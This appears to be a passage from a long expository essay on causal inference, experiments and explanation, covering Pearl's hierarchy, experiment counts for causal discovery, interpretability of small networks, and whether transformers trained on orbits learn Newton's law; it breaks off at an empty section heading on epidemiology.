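| Model | Average Y when X happens to be 2 | Average Y when she sets X to 2 | Average X when she sets Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A third variable causes both | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace the experiment. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, describes a 2006 result by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues for linear relationships with noise that is not bell-shaped. If no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones, observations alone are enough to determine the direction of causation. For example, let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. For every value of X, Y is spread evenly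 over six numbers. But when Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6, and when Y is 12, X must be 6. X is therefore not a linear function of Y plus independent noise, so only "X causes Y" fits the assumptions. If the noise were bell-shaped, X would also have the same scatter for every value of Y, and the observations would fit both directions.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three kinds of questions, about what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with an invented disease. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to it. A drug helps these patients and harms the others. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant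 patients have.

In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors give it mainly to people who were likely to survive anyway.

In this example, someone who knew how the doctors decide could work out the 25% and 40% without an experiment. Among patients with the same blood pressure, chance determines who gets the drug, so it is fair to compare those who got it with those who didn't.

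| Patients | Share of all patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each group by its size gives 25% for treating everyone and 40% for treating nobody. The calculation assumes that only blood pressure links the doctors' choices to the patients' chances, and the table would look the same if that were false.

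Bareinboim and colleagues prove that some such assumption is nearly always necessary. They represent a mechanism as a structural causal model, which has a rule for each variable that gives its value from other variables and from random outside factors. Their causal hierarchy theorem, in words, is:

For almost every structural causal model, complete observational data do not determine the results of all interventions, and the results of all interventions do not determine everything that would have happened under other circumstances.

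"Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The proof that observations are insufficient starts with any model whose variables affect each other and replaces it with one in which a single hidden variable determines all of them. The hidden variable can reproduce every pattern in the observations, but setting one visible variable no longer affects the others.

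Some questions remain open even after every possible intervention. Suppose a trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Both accounts predict 50% survival in each group, however large the trial. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway on the first account, and would have lived without it on the second. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that nobody can rerun the experiment on patients who have taken a drug to see how they would have done without it.

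Trials can still narrow the possibilities, as they did for Manski's ranges. If 90% of patients survive with a treatment and 20% survive without it, at most 20% would survive with or without it. The treatment therefore saves at least 70% of patients, and at most the 80% who would otherwise die. When both survival rates are 50%, the treatment could save anywhere from none of the patients to half of them.

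The three-lever box is an exception to the theorem. Each setting of its levers always gives the same result, so the complete table also shows what the lamp would have done if someone had moved a different lever. Such exceptions have probability zero in the space of all models, but they are not rare in practice because people build many devices to be this predictable.

### How many experiments are enough

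Suppose three variables x, y and z are all correlated, but x and z are unrelated among cases with the same value of y. If there are no hidden variables, x may affect y, which affects z; z may affect y, which affects x; or y may affect both x and z. One experiment that sets y at random will distinguish these three structures, because only the variables that y affects will change with it.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) showed in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that, for more than two variables, N − 1 experiments that each randomise one variable are enough to determine how the variables affect one another. The experimenter then randomises at least one variable in every pair, so she can tell which way any influence between the two runs. If she can randomise several variables at once, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm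 of N. For 1,000 variables, about ten experiments could replace 999.

These results assume perfect data and more besides:

- No variable affects itself through a loop.
- No unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones.
- Variables are correlated only if there is some causal connection between them.
- Different effects never cancel out so exactly that connected variables look unrelated.

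Unmeasured common causes are hard to rule out in practice, and they are one of the main reasons for randomising. Eberhardt proved that if such causes are possible, working out the causal structure of N variables may take N experiments, at least one of which sets all but one of the variables at once. With ten variables, that means controlling nine together, which may be too expensive, unethical or impossible.

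Eberhardt gives an example with three on-off variables, in which x affects y and y affects z. A hidden variable u affects both x and z, and another, v, affects both y and z. He found two sets of probabilities, one in which x also affects z directly and one in which it doesn't, that give identical results when the experimenter only observes and when she sets any one of the three variables. The results differ only when she sets x and y together. If she sets both on, z is on 80% of the time in either case. If she sets x off and y on, z is on 80% of the time without the direct effect and 77.75% of the time with it.

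In a further example, even that experiment fails to detect the direct effect of x on z. With y on, switching x on changes the probability of z from 80% to 82.5%, 77.5%, 70% or 90%, depending on u and v. The four combinations of u and v are equally common, so the changes average to zero. No experiment on x, y and z alone can detect the effect, but an experimenter who could also set u and v would find it. The effect would also show up in a population where u and v were usually both off, because x would clearly raise the probability of z there.

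This example is awkward for the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On his definition, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on x changes z while interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed. So x is not a direct cause of z relative to the three visible variables, but it becomes one when u and v are added. The definition is consistent, but two experimenters who chose different sets could both apply it correctly and disagree about whether x directly causes z.

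Assuming that every relationship is linear removes the problem. Suppose that x has a correlation of 0.5 with both y and z when experimenters set x, and that y has a correlation of 0.4 with z when they set y. The route through y accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the correlation between x and z, so the direct effect must account for the other 0.3. Eberhardt, Patrik Hoyer and Richard Scheines proved in 2010 that experiments on one variable at a time are enough for any linear system, even with hidden common causes, loops and effects that cancel. Eberhardt doesn't know how common his awkward examples are but thinks they may be rare.

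Experiments do not always require complete control of a variable. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, also analyse "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Offering people money to exercise is an example, since their health and habits still affect whether they exercise.

### Choosing the next experiment

When several models fit the data, a good next experiment is one where their predictions differ by much more than the likely measurement error. Take the line y = x and the curve y = x + 0.01(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), which agree at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. They differ by less than 0.006 at x = 2.5 and by 1.2 at x = 6. If the typical measurement error is 0.1, one measurement at x = 6 is enough to tell them apart, but at x = 2.5 it would take more than a thousand.

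When each experiment has only two possible results, the best one splits the remaining probability between them as evenly as possible. Every untried setting of the three-lever box splits it evenly, but no code for the combination lock does.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers deterministic models that share a history but respond differently to interventions. It measures how far an experimenter has to depart from that history to tell the models apart; for the box, moving one lever is enough.

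Programs can automate the choice of experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto describe one called LLM-ACES, which fits several candidate equations to the data and then runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. For a model of an oral drug, Shetty and Braga-Neto's own program reported that more oral doses would never determine all the parameters, and recommended an intravenous dose, as pharmacologists do. An intravenous dose puts a known amount of the drug into the blood, whereas the body may absorb only part of a pill.

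Choosing experiments where candidate models disagree works only if the candidates include a good one. McCormick's neural networks agreed closely about the missing pea cross and were all wrong, so their disagreement would have been a poor guide to where to experiment. White and colleagues found that experiments chosen to suit one model can also expose details that the model leaves out. Exposing those details helps in rejecting the model, but not in estimating its parameters.

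Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how much a language model gains from choosing its own experiments. They mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind the best current ones. The model had to describe three kinds of black box: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, rules about which strings of letters are allowed, and a formula from economics that compares the value of two baskets of goods. One string rule, for example, allows only a run of As followed by the same number of Bs.

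When GPT-4o saw only randomly chosen examples, its descriptions stopped improving after about ten. A Bayesian program designed for each task kept improving up to 100 examples, so the extra examples contained useful information. GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of box when it started with ten examples and could then make up to 50 queries of its own.

To find out why, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from these sessions as ready-made data. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself, which suggests that part of the benefit came from testing its own ideas. But the ready-made data left out the analysis GPT-4o had written while choosing its queries, which may explain some of the difference. The Bayesian program did not consistently gain from GPT-4o's queries either. The experiment therefore shows more about how GPT-4o used evidence than about which evidence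 is best.

Seventeen of 20 failed descriptions of programs based on random examples were too complicated, while 16 of 20 failures on the economic formula involved overlooking information in the data.

Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) tested what data could reveal about hidden charges in a simulated universe. AI agents reached a set level of explanation in all 8 runs when the experiments varied the charges, and in 1 of 8 when they did not. This comparison is not a clean measure of the agents' ability, because the instructions for the runs with varied charges also mentioned that each body had a hidden property.

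### What opening the box adds

Moore's limits hold for an experimenter who can only apply inputs and read outputs. In the essay *Gears vs Behavior*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. A statistical model trained on hundreds of thousands of measurements predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly, but it does not show whether the box contains three gears or five.

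A row of three gears and a row of five can produce the same rotation. Suppose that in each row a crank turns the first gear, which has 20 teeth, and the last gear, which has 40, turns a wheel. Two turns of the crank then move 40 teeth past each point of contact and turn the wheel once, whatever the sizes of the gears in between. Each contact reverses the direction of rotation, so the wheel turns the same way as the crank with three gears (two reversals) or five (four reversals).

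Someone who opens the box can use what she finds to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Data collected only by turning the crank by hand don't show what happens with a motor attached. Meshing gears must keep the two-to-one ratio as long as their teeth stay intact, but a smooth belt might keep it at low speed and slip at high speed. Wentworth also imagines a switch on the box that nobody has ever flipped, which disconnects the gears. Anyone who looks inside can see what it would do.

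Wentworth's claim that the motor "won't be a problem" once we know what the gears look like seems too strong. To predict the speed at which the teeth will break, an observer who has counted them also needs to know what the gears are made of and how that material behaves under stress. Norton thinks all induction relies on local facts of this kind.

Dividing the box into parts also requires checking that the parts interact only where they seem to. Wentworth notes that if a gearbox consists of two separate halves, an observer can hit one half with a hammer and still predict how the other will behave. The prediction may fail if the halves also affect each other in a way the observer has missed.

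His example from economics is the Phillips curve. In nearly a century of data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which might suggest that a government could keep unemployment low by allowing permanent inflation. Economists cannot inspect the mechanism of an economy directly, but they had independent knowledge of how individual workers and firms behave. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman modelled the expectations of those workers and firms, and predicted that the relationship would break down once people came to expect inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years.

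Such knowledge can also help someone infer internal structure from behaviour. The nineteenth-century astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined the recorded frequencies with what he knew about making dice. He reasoned that the last cut would be the hardest to make accurately, and that the hollow spots would make some faces slightly lighter. He concluded that the white die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces than along its other two axes. The frequencies alone could not have shown this, but anyone who found the die could check it with callipers.

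### Complete access without an explanation

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502's circuits and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip starting up three video games, record the state of every transistor and change any part of the simulation.

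"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 processor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games happen to need while starting up, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this experiment that the chip has special transistors for Donkey Kong.

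Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as some nerve cells respond to brightness. None of the five examples Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting that brightness. Other methods found real structure. One detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another identified the clock signal that keeps the chip in step.

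They were looking for the kind of explanation that computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that performs arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, even though the simulation could reproduce everything the chip did.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways and that they used the methods naively. They also studied only the first moments of three games. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Their study shows that removing a part reveals whether a system needs it under the tested conditions, which can be very different from revealing what the part does. The study does not show that these methods fail on brains.

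In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992), the scientists go further and trace every step. A wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has red, green and amber lights. In billions of trials, button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* the green one. Each press sends a different sequence of 10,000 ones and zeros along the wire.

The scientists open both boxes and find ordinary computers. They can follow any sequence through the program in box B until a light comes on. But they find nothing that all the red sequences have in common, and they can't predict the light for a new sequence without running the program or simulating every step.

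Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain them. Each box's computer contains a huge database of facts. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence, in a standard computer code for text, that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and shows red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't a proper sentence. With this explanation, anyone can make the red light flash by sending "Houses are bigger than peanuts". The scientists had found that about one press in a billion gave the wrong colour, as one would expect if the databases occasionally disagreed.

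Dennett argues that no description of the sequences purely as patterns of ones and zeros could replace this explanation in practice. Such a description must exist, because the computers respond only to the patterns, but it would be too long to use. One weakness of the fable is that real scientists would probably have tried reading the sequences as text. Another is that its scientists learned the solution from the builders, while people who study a brain or a trained neural network have nobody to ask and no guarantee that a short description exists.

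### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for understandable algorithms inside trained neural networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's usual tests would pick out a single explanation (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They trained a very small network, with two internal layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. XOR is also the rule for the three-lever box when C is down.

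There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. Here are two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The two formulas always give the same final answer, but their steps differ. When A and B are both 1, the two bracketed operations in the first formula both give 1, while those in the second both give 0. Looking at the neurons should show which formula the network uses.

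In one of two approaches, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical operation consistent with its activity and inputs. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

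In the other approach, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test an explanation, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. The explanation passed only if the outputs matched every time. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network, including perfect matches for both.

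The numbers are large partly because a neuron's activity can be read in more than one way. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". If we count only activity above 0.7, it computes "A and B". Its activity contains both, and later neurons may use either or both.

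As the number of neurons in each internal layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

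If two different circuits can each compute XOR on their own, the network may simply contain a spare. The 85 circuits are therefore not 85 incompatible claims about what the network can do, but they do conflict as claims about which circuit the intact network relies on. A test that removes the rest of the network is poorly suited to identifying that circuit.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the circuit with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this still left more than one explanation. They also suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger systems needs to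 show why.

Later in 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if neurons can be matched to an algorithm in arbitrarily complicated ways, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect matching scores for language models with random, untrained connections, which could not do the task. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple matchings, but then the conclusion again depends on an assumption about how the network stores information.

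### When the test changes the system

An experimenter can set only the variables she knows about, and setting one may alter the system in other ways. Giving a patient a pill, for example, changes both the chemicals in her body and what she expects to happen. Doctors use dummy pills to separate these effects, but they could do this only after realising that expectations matter.

In Dennett's fable, the scientists test box B by altering sequences from box A, and the amber light, which they had never seen, comes on almost every time. This happens because changing one digit usually turns a letter into a different character, and box B rejects any sentence with a spelling mistake. To the scientists, it seems as if the box had detected their interference. Someone who had studied only altered sequences would have learned a lot about what turns on the amber light, but almost nothing about what turns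 on the red and green ones.

Interpretability researchers have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's internal activity can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use. The output may then change as a proposed explanation predicts, even though the network does not normally work that way. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for control, but not for learning what produces the network's normal behaviour.

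Even a flawless experiment cannot settle how finely to divide the system into parts. Jonas and Kording cite David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Two chips can add numbers by the same procedure with different transistors, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on which of the three the question is about.

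## Predicting well and explaining

A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Similarly, someone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason for the height. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives both examples as reasons to think that explanation has more to do with causes than with the ability to predict.

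The difference between predicting and explaining matters when somebody interferes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing its needle down will not bring one on. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation has to let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field is proportional to the charge per metre of wire divided by the distance from the wire, so doubling the distance would halve the field. Coulomb's law, from which this formula follows, also gives the field the wire would have produced if someone had bent it into a circle.

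These questions are about interventions. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an ideal intervention on a cause affects the outcome only through that cause. Dummy pills help to ensure this in a drug trial. On this account, one model explains better than another if it is correct about a wider range of changes.

### How it could work and how it does work

A mechanistic explanation must do more than correctly predict a system's outputs from its inputs. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They give the same answers as a person doing multiplication, but most people don't multiply that way. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver starts with models that reproduce a system's behaviour without describing what is inside it. A "how-possibly" model adds parts that could produce the behaviour, and a "how-actually"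 model describes the parts that do. "How-plausibly" models lie in between and fit what scientists already know about the parts.

Craver's main case is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve. The equations predicted many features of nerve impulses, yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* treats the same equations as a model of explanation, because they show sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. These judgments concern different questions. The equations explain why the voltage rises and falls, given how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane, but not how the membrane lets them through. Later researchers explained that by finding the channels the ions pass through.

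A mechanistic explanation therefore needs evidence beyond a good fit. Data-equivalent models can differ in what they imply about an untried setting or a hidden part, and anyone who offers one of them as the explanation is committed to those implications. Support for them has to come from a new setting, a measurement of the parts, or independently supported background knowledge.

### Ptolemy's circles

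In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, from the second century AD, each planet moved on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle, the deferent. This reproduced the way planets sometimes appear to stop and go backwards against the stars.

It worked for a good reason. Let P be the position of Mars relative to the Sun, and E the position of the Earth relative to the Sun. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction of

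P − E = P + (−E).

If both orbits are circles, P traces a large circle, the deferent, and −E adds a smaller one, the epicycle. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars was really the Earth's motion. He gave it a radius of 39.5 units and the deferent a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. By modern measurements, the Earth's average distance from the Sun is 0.656 times that of Mars.

In Ptolemy's model, scaling both of a planet's circles by the same factor does not change the planet's direction in the sky, so his data could not determine how far away each planet was. He placed the circles of Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where its sunlit side would always face mostly away from us and its disc would never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw it nearly full through a telescope, which earlier astronomers did not have.

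This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not that of Tycho Brahe, who had the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Brahe's system has the same P − E for every planet as Copernicus's, so it predicts the same directions, distances and phases. To choose between the two, astronomers needed something other than the relative positions of the planets. Newton's mechanics gave them a reason for the light Earth to go around the heavy Sun, and they later detected the Earth's motion in tiny shifts in the apparent positions of the stars.

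According to The Transmitter's article, predictive accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy, but that comparison leaves out Kepler. The best tables before Kepler's were sometimes wrong about Mars's position by nearly five degrees, and his elliptical orbits reduced the error to a fraction of a degree. Newton's theory also let astronomers answer questions they couldn't answer with Ptolemy's circles, such as what Mars would do if something slowed it down.

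### A relation that fails when policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation fitted under one economic policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. The Phillips curve shows how this happens. In this invented example, all figures are percentages, and the true rule is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

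Employers hire more people when prices rise faster than anyone had allowed for when setting wages. Suppose that for decades the central bank aims at 2% inflation and the actual rate varies at random between 0% and 4%. People sensibly expect 2% every year, so the rule becomes

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

A statistician who knows nothing about expectations will find that this second formula fits every year perfectly. The formula suggests that steady inflation of 4% would hold unemployment at 4%, so the government tries this policy.

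| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, typical year | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| New policy, first year | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| New policy, second year | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| New policy, later years | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The formula fails even though 4% inflation lies within the tested range. Unemployment also depended on expected inflation, which was unobserved, stayed at 2% throughout the record, and moved when the policy changed. If people always expect last year's inflation rate, the government can hold unemployment at 4% only by raising inflation by another two points every year.

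Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts that many economists then began to derive their models from individuals' expectations and decisions. But such a model gives only a how-possibly account until somebody checks that people behave as it assumes. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models of this kind were less stable across changes in American monetary policy than simpler models fitted to past data.

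### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

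The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, which means they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that a planet has not moved since the last observation already accounts for about 99.8% of the variation within an orbit. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the guess's, and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

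A physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new problem after seeing a few examples. To test the network in the same way, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little further training on new tasks:

- They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave different answers for orbits that were nearly the same in these respects, and similar answers for orbits that were very different.
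- They gave it 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets of our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor.
- They trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include distance at all.

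A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The task was therefore possible given those quantities, but the network had to work them out from positions. The force depends on the planet's mass, which the positions could not reveal because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two true forces from each test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal both masses. That network also failed, producing a formula in which the force shrank exponentially with distance.

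The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network used five different laws. A program that searches for a formula will return an odd formula whenever the predictions are inaccurate, and it can return a different one for a different sample of errors.

A second experiment suggests that such networks instead learn just enough about a system to predict its next step. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on the moves of the board game Othello, and nearly all the moves the networks then predicted were legal. When the researchers trained one network further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew allowed the same legal next moves as the real one.

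### Why the network missed the law

Sometimes the data contain too little information to identify a law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. A body that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 then follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even a perfect, endless recording of its motion would fit both laws equally well.

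Releasing the body from rest at a distance of 2 distinguishes the two laws, because the acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. By time 0.4 the two positions differ by 0.138. If measurements have a typical error of 0.1, someone who starts with no preference between the laws will choose the wrong one 25% of the time after one release and 0.3% of the time after 16 releases.

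The data used by Vafa and colleagues ruled out a spring-like force, so this rival law does not explain their network's failure. Many of the orbits were noticeably elliptical, and a spring-like force would put the star at the centre of the ellipse, while gravity puts it at a focus, to one side. But the network didn't need any law of force to predict the next position, since it could have fitted an ellipse to the earlier ones.

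Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network's design mattered. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols were close together. It learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random error during training so that small mistakes would not build up.

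They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Elementary mechanics suggests why. For a short time step Δ,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ².

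A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, at least in effect, to predict the third, but one given a hundred can predict the next by extending the curve.

The networks given more positions also predicted better, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked one that fits ellipses over the one that represents forces. One limit of this result is that the central body had the same strength in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. Another is that reading a force from a network does not show that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

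In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting network to also estimate angular momentum, which stays constant in an orbit. Its average squared error in position fell from 0.86 to 0.14, in units based on the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the error was lower in all five pairs of runs. But accurate forecasts and correct physics did not always go together, since the network with the best forecasts kept angular momentum less steady than one with worse forecasts.

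Christou and colleagues also gave networks 25 true forces from each orbit and scored the direction of the forces the networks predicted elsewhere. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement. Their best method raised the score from 0.34 to 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, it raised the score from 0.27 to 0.41. These scores come from a single initial training run of each network, and the predicted forces are still far from Newton's law.

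Networks can do better when the designer supplies more of the answer. Vafa and colleagues cite Pablo Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### The case for judging models by prediction

Milton Friedman's model of the Phillips curve was a success for causal reasoning, but he had earlier defended judging theories by their predictions. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that unrealistic assumptions do not count against a theory if it accurately predicts what it is meant to predict. In one of his examples, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf seeks the most sunlight it can get, given its neighbours. Leaves don't actually do this, but Friedman did not think that made the theory any worse.

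Like constructive empiricism, this view does not require a theory to be true about hidden parts. It is reasonable for anyone who wants to predict and can check the predictions as they go. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that a buyer who wants to know whether a used car will keep running should look under the bonnet as well as take a test drive, because a worn part may not have failed yet. Friedman could answer that a worn part matters only because it helps predict failures. That is true, but it means that looking at the parts can improve predictions about untested conditions, so a theory's assumptions can be evidence about its future success.

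The statistician Leo Breiman made a related argument in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He described nature as a black box and complained that most statisticians assumed a simple model of its contents, then drew conclusions from that model without checking how well it predicted. He preferred flexible programs tested on new data. He also cared about what was in the box, and thought that a model that predicts badly is an unreliable guide to it.

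He also described a problem with inferring causes from a model that predicts well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from a list of 30, and several choices may predict within 1% of the best while differing on which variables matter. In a published comment, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. New cases from the same source would not test that prediction.

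Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the two aims can require different models, and that a false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose that

y = 0.1x + noise,

where x is equally often 1 and −1 and the noise has a variance of 1. A researcher with 25 observations who uses the true form has to estimate the 0.1. Her estimate has a variance of 1/25, so her average squared error on new cases is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. A colleague who wrongly assumes that x has no effect makes a constant error of 0.1 instead, and his average squared error is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. He predicts better until she has more than 100 observations. But if somebody asks what changing x would do, his answer is wrong however many observations he has.

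### When the details do not matter

Some philosophers think that leaving out a mechanism's parts can improve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* contrasts this view with Craver's position that a mechanistic explanation improves as it includes more relevant detail. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between points on a grid and sometimes collide. Real molecules don't behave this way, yet the model reproduces how real fluids flow through a pipe. Batterman and Rice argue that we understand the flow when we can show why the differences between molecules don't matter.

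A drop of ink spreading in still water is a simpler case. Suppose each particle moves one unit left or right at random at every step. The average squared distance from the start grows by 1 per step, so after 10,000 steps a typical particle is about √10,000 = 100 units away. Now suppose each particle instead stays still three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two units left or right at random. The average squared step is 1/4 × 2² = 1, so the typical distance is again 100. An observer who sees only the spreading ink cannot tell which rule the particles follow, but she doesn't need to know that to explain why the stain takes four times as long to become twice as wide.

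We can therefore answer a question despite parts of the mechanism that the data leave undetermined, as long as every mechanism still possible implies the same answer. Showing that they all imply it requires some knowledge of the parts. For example, the ink calculation assumes that steps are independent and that enormous jumps are not too common, and if either assumption fails, the stain can spread at a different rate. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied to critics in 2020 that mechanists ask only for relevant details. This brings the two sides closer than their slogans suggest, although they still disagree about whether showing that details are irrelevant is a different kind of explanation.

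### Black boxes in epidemiology

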